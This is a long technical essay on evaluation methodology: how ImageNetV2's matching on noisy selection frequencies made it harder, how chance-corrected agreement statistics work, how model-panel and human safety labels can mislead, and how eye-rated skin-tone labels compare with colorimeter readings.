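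To correct the scores, they estimated how each model would do if ImageNetV2 had the old set's distribution of true selection frequencies. The simplest estimate treats the 40-labeller frequencies as exact and reweights the new pictures accordingly. It reduces the original drop of 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 5.7 but still contains a weaker form of the same bias. A second estimate uses the jackknife, which recomputes the result with one labeller left out at a time and extrapolates from the change. It leaves a drop of 4.6 points. For the third, they fitted a mixture of beta distributions to the true frequencies, allowing for the noise from having a limited number of labellers, and a smooth curve relating true frequency to accuracy. This left a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

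The last figure, the one people quote, depends most on modelling choices. Its interval covers sampling error but not the possibility that the curves have the wrong shape, although Engstrom and colleagues got similar results with both simpler and more flexible curves. It seems safe to say that selection frequency accounts for at least half the drop and probably about 70%. The remainder could shrink further, because some workers click more readily than others whatever they are shown, which adds noise that the correction ignores. The old pictures have also passed two screenings, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones passed only the second.

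Measurement noise let harder pictures into ImageNetV2, and the models did worse because, as Recht and colleagues correctly concluded, those pictures really were harder. But the drop is weaker evidence than it first seemed that classifiers fail on a faithful copy of their own test, because ImageNetV2 matched the original less closely than researchers thought. The corrected slope is 1.01 ± 0.09, so the matching may also explain the extra gains of better models on the new set.

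### Wrong and incomplete labels

A model also loses points when it names a second object that the label leaves out. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) report that about 48% of ImageNetV2 pictures have more than one valid label, against about 16% of the original ImageNet pictures. Across the 315 models they tested, accuracy was roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original set under the usual scoring. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and it was less than one point for 78 of the models.

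These figures probably exaggerate the effect. The labels for the two sets come from different relabelling projects, and listing more objects per picture gives models more ways to be right. In an earlier check of 1,000 pictures from each set, cited by Anzaku and colleagues, the shares were 34.4% and 30.0%, a far smaller difference. This effect also can't simply be added to that of selection frequency, because labellers may hesitate to accept cluttered pictures.

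In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 of ImageNet's original test pictures and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. They estimated ImageNetV2's labelling errors indirectly, using the 6,801 pictures on which two strong models gave the same answer. That answer contradicted the label 11.15% of the time. On the original pictures, such shared answers were wrong 4.74% of the time by the corrected labels. They attribute the excess, 436 pictures, to labelling errors and call it a lower bound. The lower bound assumes that the two models are as reliable on ImageNetV2's harder pictures as on the original ones, and some of the 436 may be correctly labelled but show a second object that the models named. Volkov and colleagues also conclude that rebuilt sets amplify ImageNet's errors, but this comparison can't show that, because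 the 4.74% measures the models' mistakes, not errors in the old labels.

Label errors matter most among the pictures that every model gets wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on both sets. Of the pictures that all 66 got wrong, 61% in the old set and 67% in ImageNetV2 had a wrong label. A developer who studies only those pictures will mostly be studying labelling mistakes.

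### The argument over test-set reuse

The replications did not find the damage that theory allows, perhaps partly because publishing only the best of many models inflates scores less than one might expect. Suppose researchers tried 10,000 models, each right 80% of the time with independent errors, and published only the best. On 50,000 pictures, its score would overstate its accuracy by less than 0.8 points. Tuning can do more harm when each attempt builds on the results of the last. Recht and colleagues suggest that this harm may be limited because researchers respond mainly to clear improvements and standard training methods produce a limited range of models. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work on another safeguard, which is that a test set is harder to exploit through its total score when there are many possible classes.

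*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) suggests limits to this reassurance. It considers benchmarks that report several criteria and let users weight them as they like. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test-set size needed for safe reuse grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows, even logarithmically, the required size can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles the first requirement and multiplies the second by about 32. ImageNet's single accuracy score is the favourable case, so its record may not carry over to language-model benchmarks that report many scores.

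*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) accepts that a change in the images explains most of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 score drops, but notes that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison on the test set. It also cites one deliberately tuned model that reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. ImageNet rankings may have stayed stable partly because everyone tuned about equally hard.

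### Recent rebuilds

Full replications remain rare, and the 2026 examples are narrower. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) repeats a single effect. Researchers made composite pictures, searched for the background pairing that most reduced classifiers' accuracy, and tested it on two new draws of photographs. For 15 classifiers trained only on ImageNet, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on the first draw and 7.7 on the second. It remains unclear whether the full search finds a harder pairing than the hardest random one. On the second draw, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points more, with an interval from −1.9 to 4.4.

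Repeating a selection procedure exactly is hard. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) rebuilt LAIONet, the set that Shirali and Hardt selected by caption, from a later release of the collection because many of the original web addresses no longer worked. Twelve reviewers removed mislabelled and ambiguous pictures in two rounds, leaving 25,252 in 757 classes. Their review addresses the worry that captions mislabel pictures, but it brings back selection by appearance, which Shirali and Hardt had tried to avoid. The paper used the set to test image generators, so it does not settle how much classifiers' scores would fall.

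### Regression to the mean in matching

The fault in ImageNetV2 can arise in any replication that matches on a noisy measurement, whether of selection frequency, viewing time or the quality of a photograph. Extreme readings owe part of their size to luck, so a second reading tends to fall nearer the average of the pool. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If r is the measurement's reliability, expressed as the share of variation in the readings that reflects true differences, the expected true value is approximately

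pool mean + r × (reading − pool mean)

If two items have the same reading but come from pools with means m₁ and m₂ and equal reliability r, their true values differ on average by (1 − r)(m₁ − m₂). With a reliability of 0.7 and means of 0.8 and 0.5, the difference is 0.09. It is zero only if the measurement is perfect or the pools have the same mean. A replication is therefore too hard if its pool has a lower mean than the original's, and too easy if the mean is higher.

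The van company could easily run into this problem. Its staff chose the first 1,000 images for clarity. If three employees now rate the visibility of new frames and match them to the old ones, the new frames will be less clear than their ratings suggest, and the detector's score will fall even though the detector hasn't changed. More raters would help, as would checking the match with ratings from people who didn't do the matching. But if the same few people supply all the ratings, the company will know less than the number of ratings suggests. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) warns that ignoring this dependence can lead researchers to overestimate a dataset's statistical power, and recommends more annotators per item.

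The best protection has to be set up before anyone uses the test set. Recht and colleagues describe the ideal as collecting a larger set at the outset, splitting it at random, and keeping one part hidden for several years. They knew of no such reserve for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The van company could still create one by drawing 2,000 images and hiding a random half of them. Both halves would come from the same distribution, so the company wouldn't need to match them. At an accuracy of about 90%, a later gap of more than roughly 2.6 points between the halves would be unlikely to arise by chance, and the company should first suspect tuning on the open half.

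## How far agreement between labellers can support a label

Instruments can check some of the labels that people assign by eye, such as skin tone, but not whether a picture is unsafe, hateful or suitable for children. Rebuilding the test set only collects more opinions on those questions. Builders of such sets usually ask several people, or several AI models, and treat their agreement as evidence that a label is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the labellers would agree by chance and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Some categories may also have no single right answer.

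### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two labellers, A and B, look at the same 1,000 images. Each marks 50 as unsafe, and 30 images are in both sets of 50.

| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A: safe | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Labellers A and B agree on 960 of the 1,000 images, or 96%. Almost all of that agreement is on safe images, which are so common that if each labeller had marked 50 images unsafe at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5% of the set. When A marks an image unsafe, B does the same only 60% of the time.

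The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller marked as many images unsafe as they actually did but chose them at random. In the example, pₑ is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905, so kappa is 0.055/0.095, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce.

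Kappa also depends on how common the category is. Two labellers who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 90.5% of images whatever share of them is unsafe. If half the images are unsafe, their kappa is 0.81. If 5% are unsafe, it is 0.45. A low kappa can therefore reflect a rare category rather than inaccurate labelling, and comparing kappas between sets is misleading unless the sets have a similar share of unsafe images.

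Cohen's kappa compares two labellers. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of them, including cases where some labellers skip some images:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels for the same image, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of image. For yes-or-no labels, a pair counts as 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. For scores, disagreement is often measured as the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. In the example, Dₒ is 0.04 and Dₑ is about 0.095, so alpha is also about 0.58. The two measures differ more when one labeller marks many more images unsafe than the other, because alpha pools everyone's labels.

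The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between images:

ICC = variance between images / (variance between images + variance within images)

If the images' average scores have a variance of 3, and individual scores vary around those averages with a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.75. Some versions of the ICC count a consistent difference in strictness between labellers as error, and others ignore it. If one labeller always scores a point higher than another, a version that ignores the difference can still be 1, so a report should state which version it uses.

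All three statistics measure reliability, not validity. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually full figures for 100,440 harmful requests in ten languages, each request paired with an image. At least two people independently reviewed each candidate and kept it only if they agreed. Of 145,440 candidates, the reviewers dropped 45,000 and corrected and rechecked 18,563. Raw agreement on six quality checks ranged from 92.7% to 96.3%, and alpha from 0.85 to 0.92.

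Reviewers checking whether text in the images was valid and readable agreed 96.27% of the time, which gave an alpha of 0.923. If they answered yes or no, these two figures imply that about 40% of their answers were the less common one. In the example above, nearly the same raw agreement gave only 0.58. Agreement is harder to reach by chance with the reviewers' mix of answers, so theirs is better evidence of reliability than A and B's.

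However, most of the six checks concern how well the items were made, such as translation, image quality and whether the picture fits the request. The check closest to safety, whether the harm lies mainly in the picture or mainly in the text, had the lowest alpha (0.849). None directly measures how far people agree that a request is harmful. The reviewers also trained on shared guidelines and examples, so any mistake in the guidelines would have affected all of them. Like any consensus filter, the rule also tends to remove borderline items.

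### When two judges make the same mistakes

Human review is expensive, so some builders start with the label from an older dataset, ask a model to label the same item, and accept the label if the two match. If the source labels and the model are each wrong on 10% of images, and the only possible labels are "safe" and "unsafe", the accuracy of the accepted labels depends on how often both are wrong about the same image.

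| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Labels differ | 18% | 8% |
| Share of accepted labels that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

In general, if each labeller is wrong on a share e of the images and both are wrong on a share b, the share of accepted labels that are wrong is b / (1 − 2e + 2b). The builder sees only the agreement, which is 82% in the first column and 92% in the second, so agreement is higher in the column where more of the accepted labels are wrong. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe images, kappa would also rise, from 0.64 to 0.84. To estimate b, somebody has to check a sample of the accepted labels in another way.

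In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) used a version of this rule to build a safety test for models that answer questions about images. They collected 9,399 records from public datasets and assigned each record one of four labels, according to whether a model should answer, answer with caution, warn the user or refuse. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, labelled every record, with a second model, Qwen-VL, as a check. When the source label and the models' labels matched, Li and Liu accepted the label automatically. People dealt with conflicts and low-confidence cases, and Li and Liu removed 302 records that remained unresolved. Many of the original records had no label that fitted the four-way scheme, so the agreement on those was presumably only between models.

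Li and Liu then selected 1,200 records for the main test. Reviewers examined all 64 that the process had flagged as doubtful, corrected the labels of 45 and removed the other 19. The remaining 1,136 went into the test automatically, after a spot check of 23 of them. Even if all 23 were right, the check gives little reassurance, because a random sample of that size would contain no errors about one time in twenty if 12% of the labels were wrong.

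EviSafe's kappas of 0.89, 0.83 and 0.78 measure how closely GPT-5.4, when scoring other models' answers, matched human reviewers on 200 records. The scorer compares each answer with the stored label and is not given the image, so it could match the reviewers closely even if the label were wrong. GPT-5.4 also wrote the descriptions of the evidence behind each label. If it gets a kind of risk wrong, the same error could affect the label, the evidence and the score, and might favour tested models that share the error.

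### Labels from a panel of models

Adding more models helps only if their errors differ. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, used models to label about 1.5 million items. For images on their own, they kept those on which GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, agreed. Two models from one company may well share training data and standards for what counts as unsafe, so their agreement is closer to the second column of the table than the first.

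Wang and colleagues used three smaller models built to detect unsafe content to classify requests about images and the responses to those requests. One model can output "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and the other two only "safe" or "unsafe", which gives 12 combinations. They sorted these into five levels of risk, from unanimous "safe" to unanimous "unsafe", with three levels of disagreement in between. The model with three possible outputs takes only text as input, so it can't detect a dangerous object in a picture, though it may also avoid some of the mistakes that the other two make about pictures.

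Wang and colleagues ran the three models on two older labelled datasets to set the order of the levels. Among the items that all three models labelled "safe", 2.7% of requests and 6.6% of responses had an older label of "unsafe". If each model erred independently 10% of the time, and there were equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, the figure would be about 0.1%. Shared errors, weak models and wrong labels in the older datasets may each explain part of the difference. One of the three models, Llama Guard 4, scored 42.5 out of 100 in detecting unsafe requests in one of those datasets.

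Wang and colleagues also compared the levels with human judgement. Three annotators each judged 500 pairs of items, choosing the riskier item or calling a tie. They called a tie in 67.6% of the 500 pairs whose items had the same level. When the items were one level apart, they agreed with the scale's order in 61.8% of pairs, called a tie in 22.4% and reversed the order in 15.8%. When the gap was two or more levels, they reversed it in only 5.8%. The scale therefore puts items in roughly the right order, but a difference of one level means little. Since each pair seems to have had a single annotator, the comparison doesn't measure how far people agree with one another.

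In a second study, five annotators assigned levels directly to 600 items. The original labels exactly matched the most common human answer 52.5% of the time and were within one level of it 83.8% of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.73. That looks much better than 52.5% because most of the misses were small. A model Wang and colleagues trained on the labels matched people 59.8% of the time, more often than the labels did. Training on many items may have smoothed out some of the panel's quirks.

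People also judged 94.3% of 4,500 sampled items correct, but they were mainly checking whether each item suited its harm category and its picture, so that figure does not measure the accuracy of the five-level labels.

### Disagreement as noise

The sets above mostly treat disagreement between labellers as a sign that something is wrong with an item or its label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, note that researchers have traditionally treated it this way. If disagreement is noise, each image has one right label, and labellers miss it because they are tired, hurried or confused by the instructions. A builder can then collect more labels and average them.

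Some disagreement is clearly noise. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations in which users had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something harmful. They discarded the ratings of 19 of the raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

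Averaging reduces this sort of noise quickly. If single ratings have a reliability of r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), provided the raters' errors are independent. When r is 0.24, averaging five ratings gives a reliability of 0.61, and averaging 25 gives 0.89. A builder whose labellers often disagree can therefore still produce stable labels by averaging enough ratings.

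Removing bad raters is riskier when disagreement is one of the reasons for suspecting them. Homan and colleagues looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, repeated one answer, or took an odd amount of time, and inspected their answers by hand before excluding 31 raters. Without that inspection, a builder could easily discard sincere people with uncommon views and then report that the remaining raters agree well.

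### Disagreement as a difference between people

The other view is that people can sincerely disagree about what is harmful, partly because they have had different experiences. Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset to study this. Each of the 104 raters kept in the dataset judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't be due to one group seeing harsher material.

Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The history of lynching in the United States makes a real difference plausible, but this example is not enough to establish one, because the groups are small and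 a few of the 350 conversations would show a gap this large by chance.

Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to all the ratings that 252 raters gave to 1,340 conversations. Such models can account for differences in how strict raters are and how bad conversations are, then estimate what group membership adds. The researchers found that race, gender and age mattered in combination, with particularly strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. But some groups were very small. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so the findings about them are tentative.

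DICES also had labels from safety experts, which differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of conversations. In most of those cases (30% of all conversations), the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority label was "safe". Some of this gap comes from the voting rule, because a conversation that 40% of raters consider unsafe still counts as safe. A builder who published only the majority label would hide their disagreement.

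Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, applied a similar design to images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. The 637 raters came from 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three age ranges and five ethnic categories. Each image received ratings from 20 to 30 of these groups. Reliability was very low, at 0.24, but Rastogi and colleagues had chosen the images because they had divided earlier raters. The figure is therefore weak evidence about agreement on ordinary images, as a high figure would be if the images had been filtered for consensus.

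The differences between broad groups were modest. The probability that a woman scored an image as more harmful than a man did was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean that the two groups gave similar scores. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gender and ethnic gaps narrowed when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image.

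Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement within each group by the agreement between that group and everyone else. If disagreement were only random noise, this ratio should be near 1. It was about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27 and 1.3 for those aged 28 to 43, and both results remained significant after correction for the number of groups tested. This is good evidence that the disagreement is not only noise. But with reliability as low as 0.24, a ratio of 1.4 still means that raters within the group disagreed a great deal.

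Rastogi and colleagues used simulation to estimate how many labels would change with a different panel, repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters were each likely to flag 24 to 28 that the other panel would pass. That is about 5% to 6% of the category, in a set chosen for being contentious.

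The same data show that experts and models can agree that an image is safe when other people consider it harmful. Rastogi and colleagues compared the majority vote of raters trained in safety policy with the labels from two automatic classifiers. All three labelled 307 of the 450 bias images (68%) as safe, compared with 38% of the sexually explicit images and 35% of the violent ones. The diverse raters considered many of the bias images harmful, but a builder who accepted labels whenever the experts and classifiers agreed would have recorded those images as safe.

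Part of the policy raters' poor results comes from how Rastogi and colleagues chose the images. The person who submitted each image had called it unsafe, and they gave first priority to images that two of the five policy raters had also called unsafe, so the majority of policy raters had called those images safe before the study began. This doesn't explain why the classifiers, which played no part in the selection, passed so many of the same bias images. Rastogi and colleagues also lacked demographic details for the policy raters, so they could not separate the effects of training and background. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports the same pattern, but apparently from the same ratings, so it is not independent confirmation.

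*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) provides the main evidence against explaining disagreement by group. It tested a model that predicted how individual annotators would label social media posts for toxicity. Adding components for the annotators' demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions. An earlier analysis of the same data, which Homan and colleagues cite, found that LGBTQ+ raters were more likely to call posts toxic. Both results can be true because groups can differ on average while their members vary so much that knowing someone's group barely helps predict their labels.

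The evidence suggests that group differences are real but account for a fairly small part of the disagreement. The rest varies from person to person, through carelessness or conviction, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the two. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help, since careless answers should change more often than firm opinions.

### Whose judgement the label represents

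Even a modest difference between groups can change a label when opinion is almost evenly split. If the percentages for the lynching conversation held for all White and Black raters, 53% of a large panel with equal numbers of each would call the conversation unsafe. With nine White raters for every Black rater, only 39% would, so the majority label would no longer be "unsafe". Adding more raters in the same proportions would make either result more stable but wouldn't show which panel was appropriate.

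A builder therefore has to decide whose judgement the label should represent, just as a tester has to name a target population of images. For an image filter, the label might represent the judgement of the service's users, the people shown in the images, or specialists applying a written policy. If the builder publishes the individual votes, with whatever background details the raters agree to share, others can recompute the labels to represent a different group of people.

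Models cannot yet easily replace the missing raters. Rastogi and colleagues instructed a small version of Google's Gemma model to rate images as a member of each group would. Its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.23 with the real ratings, up from 0.02 without the instruction. A larger model might do better, but a builder would still need real ratings from each group to find out.

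## Checking labels made by eye against an instrument

A colorimeter, a small sensor held against the skin, can measure skin colour in a few seconds. Skin tone is therefore one of the few labels for which researchers can check whether labellers who agree are also right. Many tests depend on these labels. To check whether a face recogniser or pedestrian detector works less well for people with darker skin, researchers label everyone in the test images by skin tone and compare accuracy across the groups. Makers of test sets also cite these labels as evidence that a set is balanced.

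In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling procedure in detail, analysed the labellers' uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone.

### Scales for eyes and scales for instruments

Labellers mostly use one of two scales for skin tone. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the older one to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It runs from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns and tans deeply. It originally had four types, for white people, and types V and VI were added later. Doctors can assign a type by asking about sunburn, but image labellers have to guess it from a photograph. Even when assigned properly, the types correlate poorly with measured skin colour, according to *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective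 research* (2024).

The sociologist Ellis Monk developed the newer scale with Google. Its ten shades run from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and the labeller picks the closest match. *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* surveyed 2,214 people in the United States, who considered the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than Monk's. This is a reason to prefer Monk's scale, but not evidence that labellers use it accurately.

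Instruments report colour as coordinates, usually in CIELAB, a colour space designed to approximate human colour vision. L* runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, a* from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. Researchers often combine L* and b* into a single number, the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π

The factor 180/π converts the angle to degrees. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* (Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ITA categories: very light (above 55°), light (41° to 55°), intermediate (28° to 41°), tan (10° to 28°), brown (−30° to 10°) and dark (below −30°). Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an ITA of 45°, which is light. Skin with an L* of 40 and the same b* has an ITA of −34°, which is dark. The angle ignores redness, and its original categories came from more than 35,000 measurements of people of European ancestry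 (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*). Researchers added the darker categories later.

### Measuring people who had rated their own skin

Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, compared ratings with colorimeter readings in a large study. Their colorimeter images seven square millimetres of skin under its own two white lamps, so the reading doesn't depend on the room's lighting or the rest of the person's appearance. Staff calibrated it twice a day and measured both hands and both sides of the face. Readings from the left and right of the face differed by an average of 3.5 units of straight-line distance in CIELAB. The team took this as the smallest error they could expect from a human rater.

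They also designed the Colorimetric Skin Tone scale. Its ten shades are evenly spaced in lightness, from L* 20 to L* 70. Each shade has the typical hue and colour strength for its lightness, estimated from 2,517 earlier facial measurements.

In the first study, 1,747 volunteers rated their own skin on all three scales. For each scale, Cook and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the rating from measured skin colour and race. The regressions for the two palettes also included background colour and test site. The adjusted R², the share of variation explained, corrected for the number of predictors, was 0.30 for Fitzpatrick, 0.57 for Monk and 0.61 for the new scale.

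The low figure for Fitzpatrick is unsurprising for a scale about sunburn. The small gap between the two palettes is less informative, because the team derived the new scale from its own laboratory's colour measurements and then tested it against more measurements from the same laboratory. The figures also include any variation explained by race, background and test site, so they don't show how closely the ratings follow colour alone.

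### Regressing the label on the measurement

A rating can track measured colour fairly well and still be biased. Cook and colleagues tested for bias with a method that would work for any label with an instrument reading behind it:

1. Measure the property for every person or object in the sample.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the label from the measurement and from things that should not matter, such as race or the camera.
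3. Check the coefficients of the things that should not matter. They should be close to zero, because two people with the same reading should get the same label on average.
4. Divide any coefficient that is not close to zero by the coefficient of the measurement. This converts the bias from steps on the scale into the instrument's own units.

The second study applied this to photographs. Cook and colleagues chose eight people whom they had already measured, four Black and four White, with equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of lightness in each racial group. Three cameras had photographed each person on the same day. A new sample of 1,523 people each saw one picture of each subject, from a randomly chosen camera, and matched the skin to a shade on either the Monk scale or the new scale. For the new scale, the fitted model was

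rating = constant − 0.164 × L* − 2.18 × W + other terms

where W is 1 for a White subject and 0 for a Black subject. The other terms covered hue, colour strength, the subject's gender, the camera, and the rater's race and gender. One extra unit of lightness moved the rating 0.164 steps towards the light end, while being White moved it 2.18 steps. Dividing 2.18 by 0.164 gives 13.3, so raters judged White subjects as if their skin were 13.3 L* units lighter than that of Black subjects with the same reading. The volunteers in the first study had readings between about 30 and 70, so this bias covers a third of the range.

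The table shows how much lighter each factor made skin seem, in L* units.

| Task | Comparison | New scale | Monk scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating oneself | White rather than Black volunteer | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| Rating oneself | Palette on white rather than grey | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Rating photographs | White rather than Black subject | 13.3 | 17.6 |
| Rating photographs | Black rather than White rater | 2.1 | 2.7 |
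| Rating photographs | Camera with the lightest rather than the darkest pictures | 5.7 | 5.1 |

### Why agreement gave no warning

The raters were very consistent, with an intraclass correlation (the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between subjects) of 0.81 to 0.92, depending on the scale and camera. A tester who looked only at those figures would have accepted the labels.

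A bias that all raters share can raise the intraclass correlation, because it makes the subjects seem more different. With a variance of 3 between subjects and 1 within them, the correlation is 0.75, as in the earlier example with images. Suppose every rater rates half the subjects 2.18 steps lighter because of those subjects' race, and race is unrelated to colour in this group. The variance between subjects grows by 2.18²/4, or about 1.19, and the intraclass correlation rises to 0.81.

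Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all rated White subjects lighter than Black subjects with similar instrument readings. About 250 people rated each picture on each scale, so a larger or more diverse panel would probably not have removed the bias. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) recommends at least two labellers from each of five regions. That is sensible when labellers differ by region, but it cannot correct a mistake they all make.

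Details of the task can also change how much labellers agree. In an experiment with 165 participants, Barrett and colleagues found that agreement depended on whether the image included a face and on the order in which the scale's shades appeared.

### How much eight faces can show

The 95% interval for the race coefficient is narrow, from 2.04 to 2.33 steps, but it comes from about 6,000 ratings of only eight people. The model uses the differences between those eight to estimate six numbers: the constant and the effects of lightness, hue, colour strength, race and gender. That leaves very little information to separate race from anything else the four White subjects shared, such as lighter hair, so the 13.3 figure could change a lot with different faces.

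The direction of the bias is much more certain. Two pairs of subjects had similar lightness readings but different races, and raters of every race gave the White member of each pair a lighter rating, whichever camera had taken the picture. The 1,747 self-ratings show a bias in the same direction, about half as large. Cook and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by the psychologists Levin and Banaji, which found that the perceived race of a greyscale face affects how light people think it is.

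Errors in the colorimeter's readings could produce a false race effect through regression to the mean, as in the matching of ImageNetV2, but the effect would be small. If the groups' true averages were 20 L* units apart and the readings had a reliability of 0.95 within each group, a Black and a White subject with the same reading would differ in true lightness by (1 − 0.95) × 20, or one unit, on average. Weir and colleagues, who used a different colorimeter, measured each patch of skin three times and found the readings very stable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.98.

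### Computing skin tone from the photograph

Pixel values depend on the lighting, the exposure and the camera's processing as well as on skin tone, so a tester who calculates skin tone from them to avoid human bias may introduce other errors. In Cook and colleagues' pictures, the same eight faces were on average 21.7 L* units darker on one camera than on another. If b* stayed the same, a shift of that size would lower the ITA of skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 from 45° to −24°, changing its category from "light" to "brown".

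Human raters were much less affected by the change of camera. Average face lightness differed by about 23 units between the cameras with the lightest and darkest pictures, but the ratings differed by the equivalent of only 5 or 6 units. Raters apparently used the rest of the picture to allow for exposure. This reliance on context may also let a subject's race influence the rating.

Medical photographs can be just as unreliable. Weir and colleagues calculated ITA from dermoscopic images (magnified pictures of the skin) and compared it with colorimeter readings from the same places on the body. The intraclass correlation was between 0.00 and 0.19, depending on the lighting mode. Two people using the Monk scale in the clinic agreed fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.75. At least four weeks later, one of them rated the same skin from full-body photographs. Compared with the clinic ratings,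 these ratings were 0.70 steps lighter for photographs taken under white light and 0.15 steps darker for those taken under cross-polarised light, which reduces glare.

In *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025) tested skin-colour algorithms on 10,000 computer-rendered dermoscopic images. The amount of melanin, the skin's main pigment, was known exactly for each image, and the images were rendered under 18 kinds of lighting. They predicted each algorithm's ITA from melanin alone, then from melanin and lighting together. If lighting did not affect an algorithm, including it would not improve the prediction.

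| Method | Variation explained by melanin | By melanin and lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Typical colour of the skin outside the lesion | 50% | 72% |
| Most common skin colour after grouping similar pixels | 47% | 68% |
| Lightest patch near the edge, after calibration | 39% | 70% |

Lighting accounts for more than a fifth of the variation, which is too much to call the first two methods lighting-invariant, as Benčević and colleagues do. The first method also had the advantage of an exact outline of each lesion, which software would have to estimate in a real image. A neural network sorted the images into Fitzpatrick types more accurately than any of the three methods (72% against at most 29%, averaged over the types), but it had trained on images from the same rendering program and may not work on real skin.

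Calculating colour from pixels is more promising when the picture includes something of known colour, though photographs from the web rarely do. Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, used police-style portraits of African-American men taken against a standard grey background. At first, three human raters all chose the same Fitzpatrick skin type for only about a third of the portraits, and showing them example faces for each type did not help. The researchers then scaled the red, green and blue values in each portrait so that the background averaged 119 in each colour. This made every background the same grey and the raters slightly more consistent.

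### Labelling people nobody can measure

Most test sets use photographs of strangers taken from the web, so the skin-tone labels have to come from the pictures. For *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,564 people in 42,313 of these photographs on the Monk scale. One annotator labelled everyone, following a ten-page guide that prohibited inferences from race. Two others labelled 1,000 of the people, 100 from each shade. Annotators chose the same shade 38.8% of the time and were within one step of each other 88% of the time. Even so, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.935 and the intraclass correlation was 0.939.

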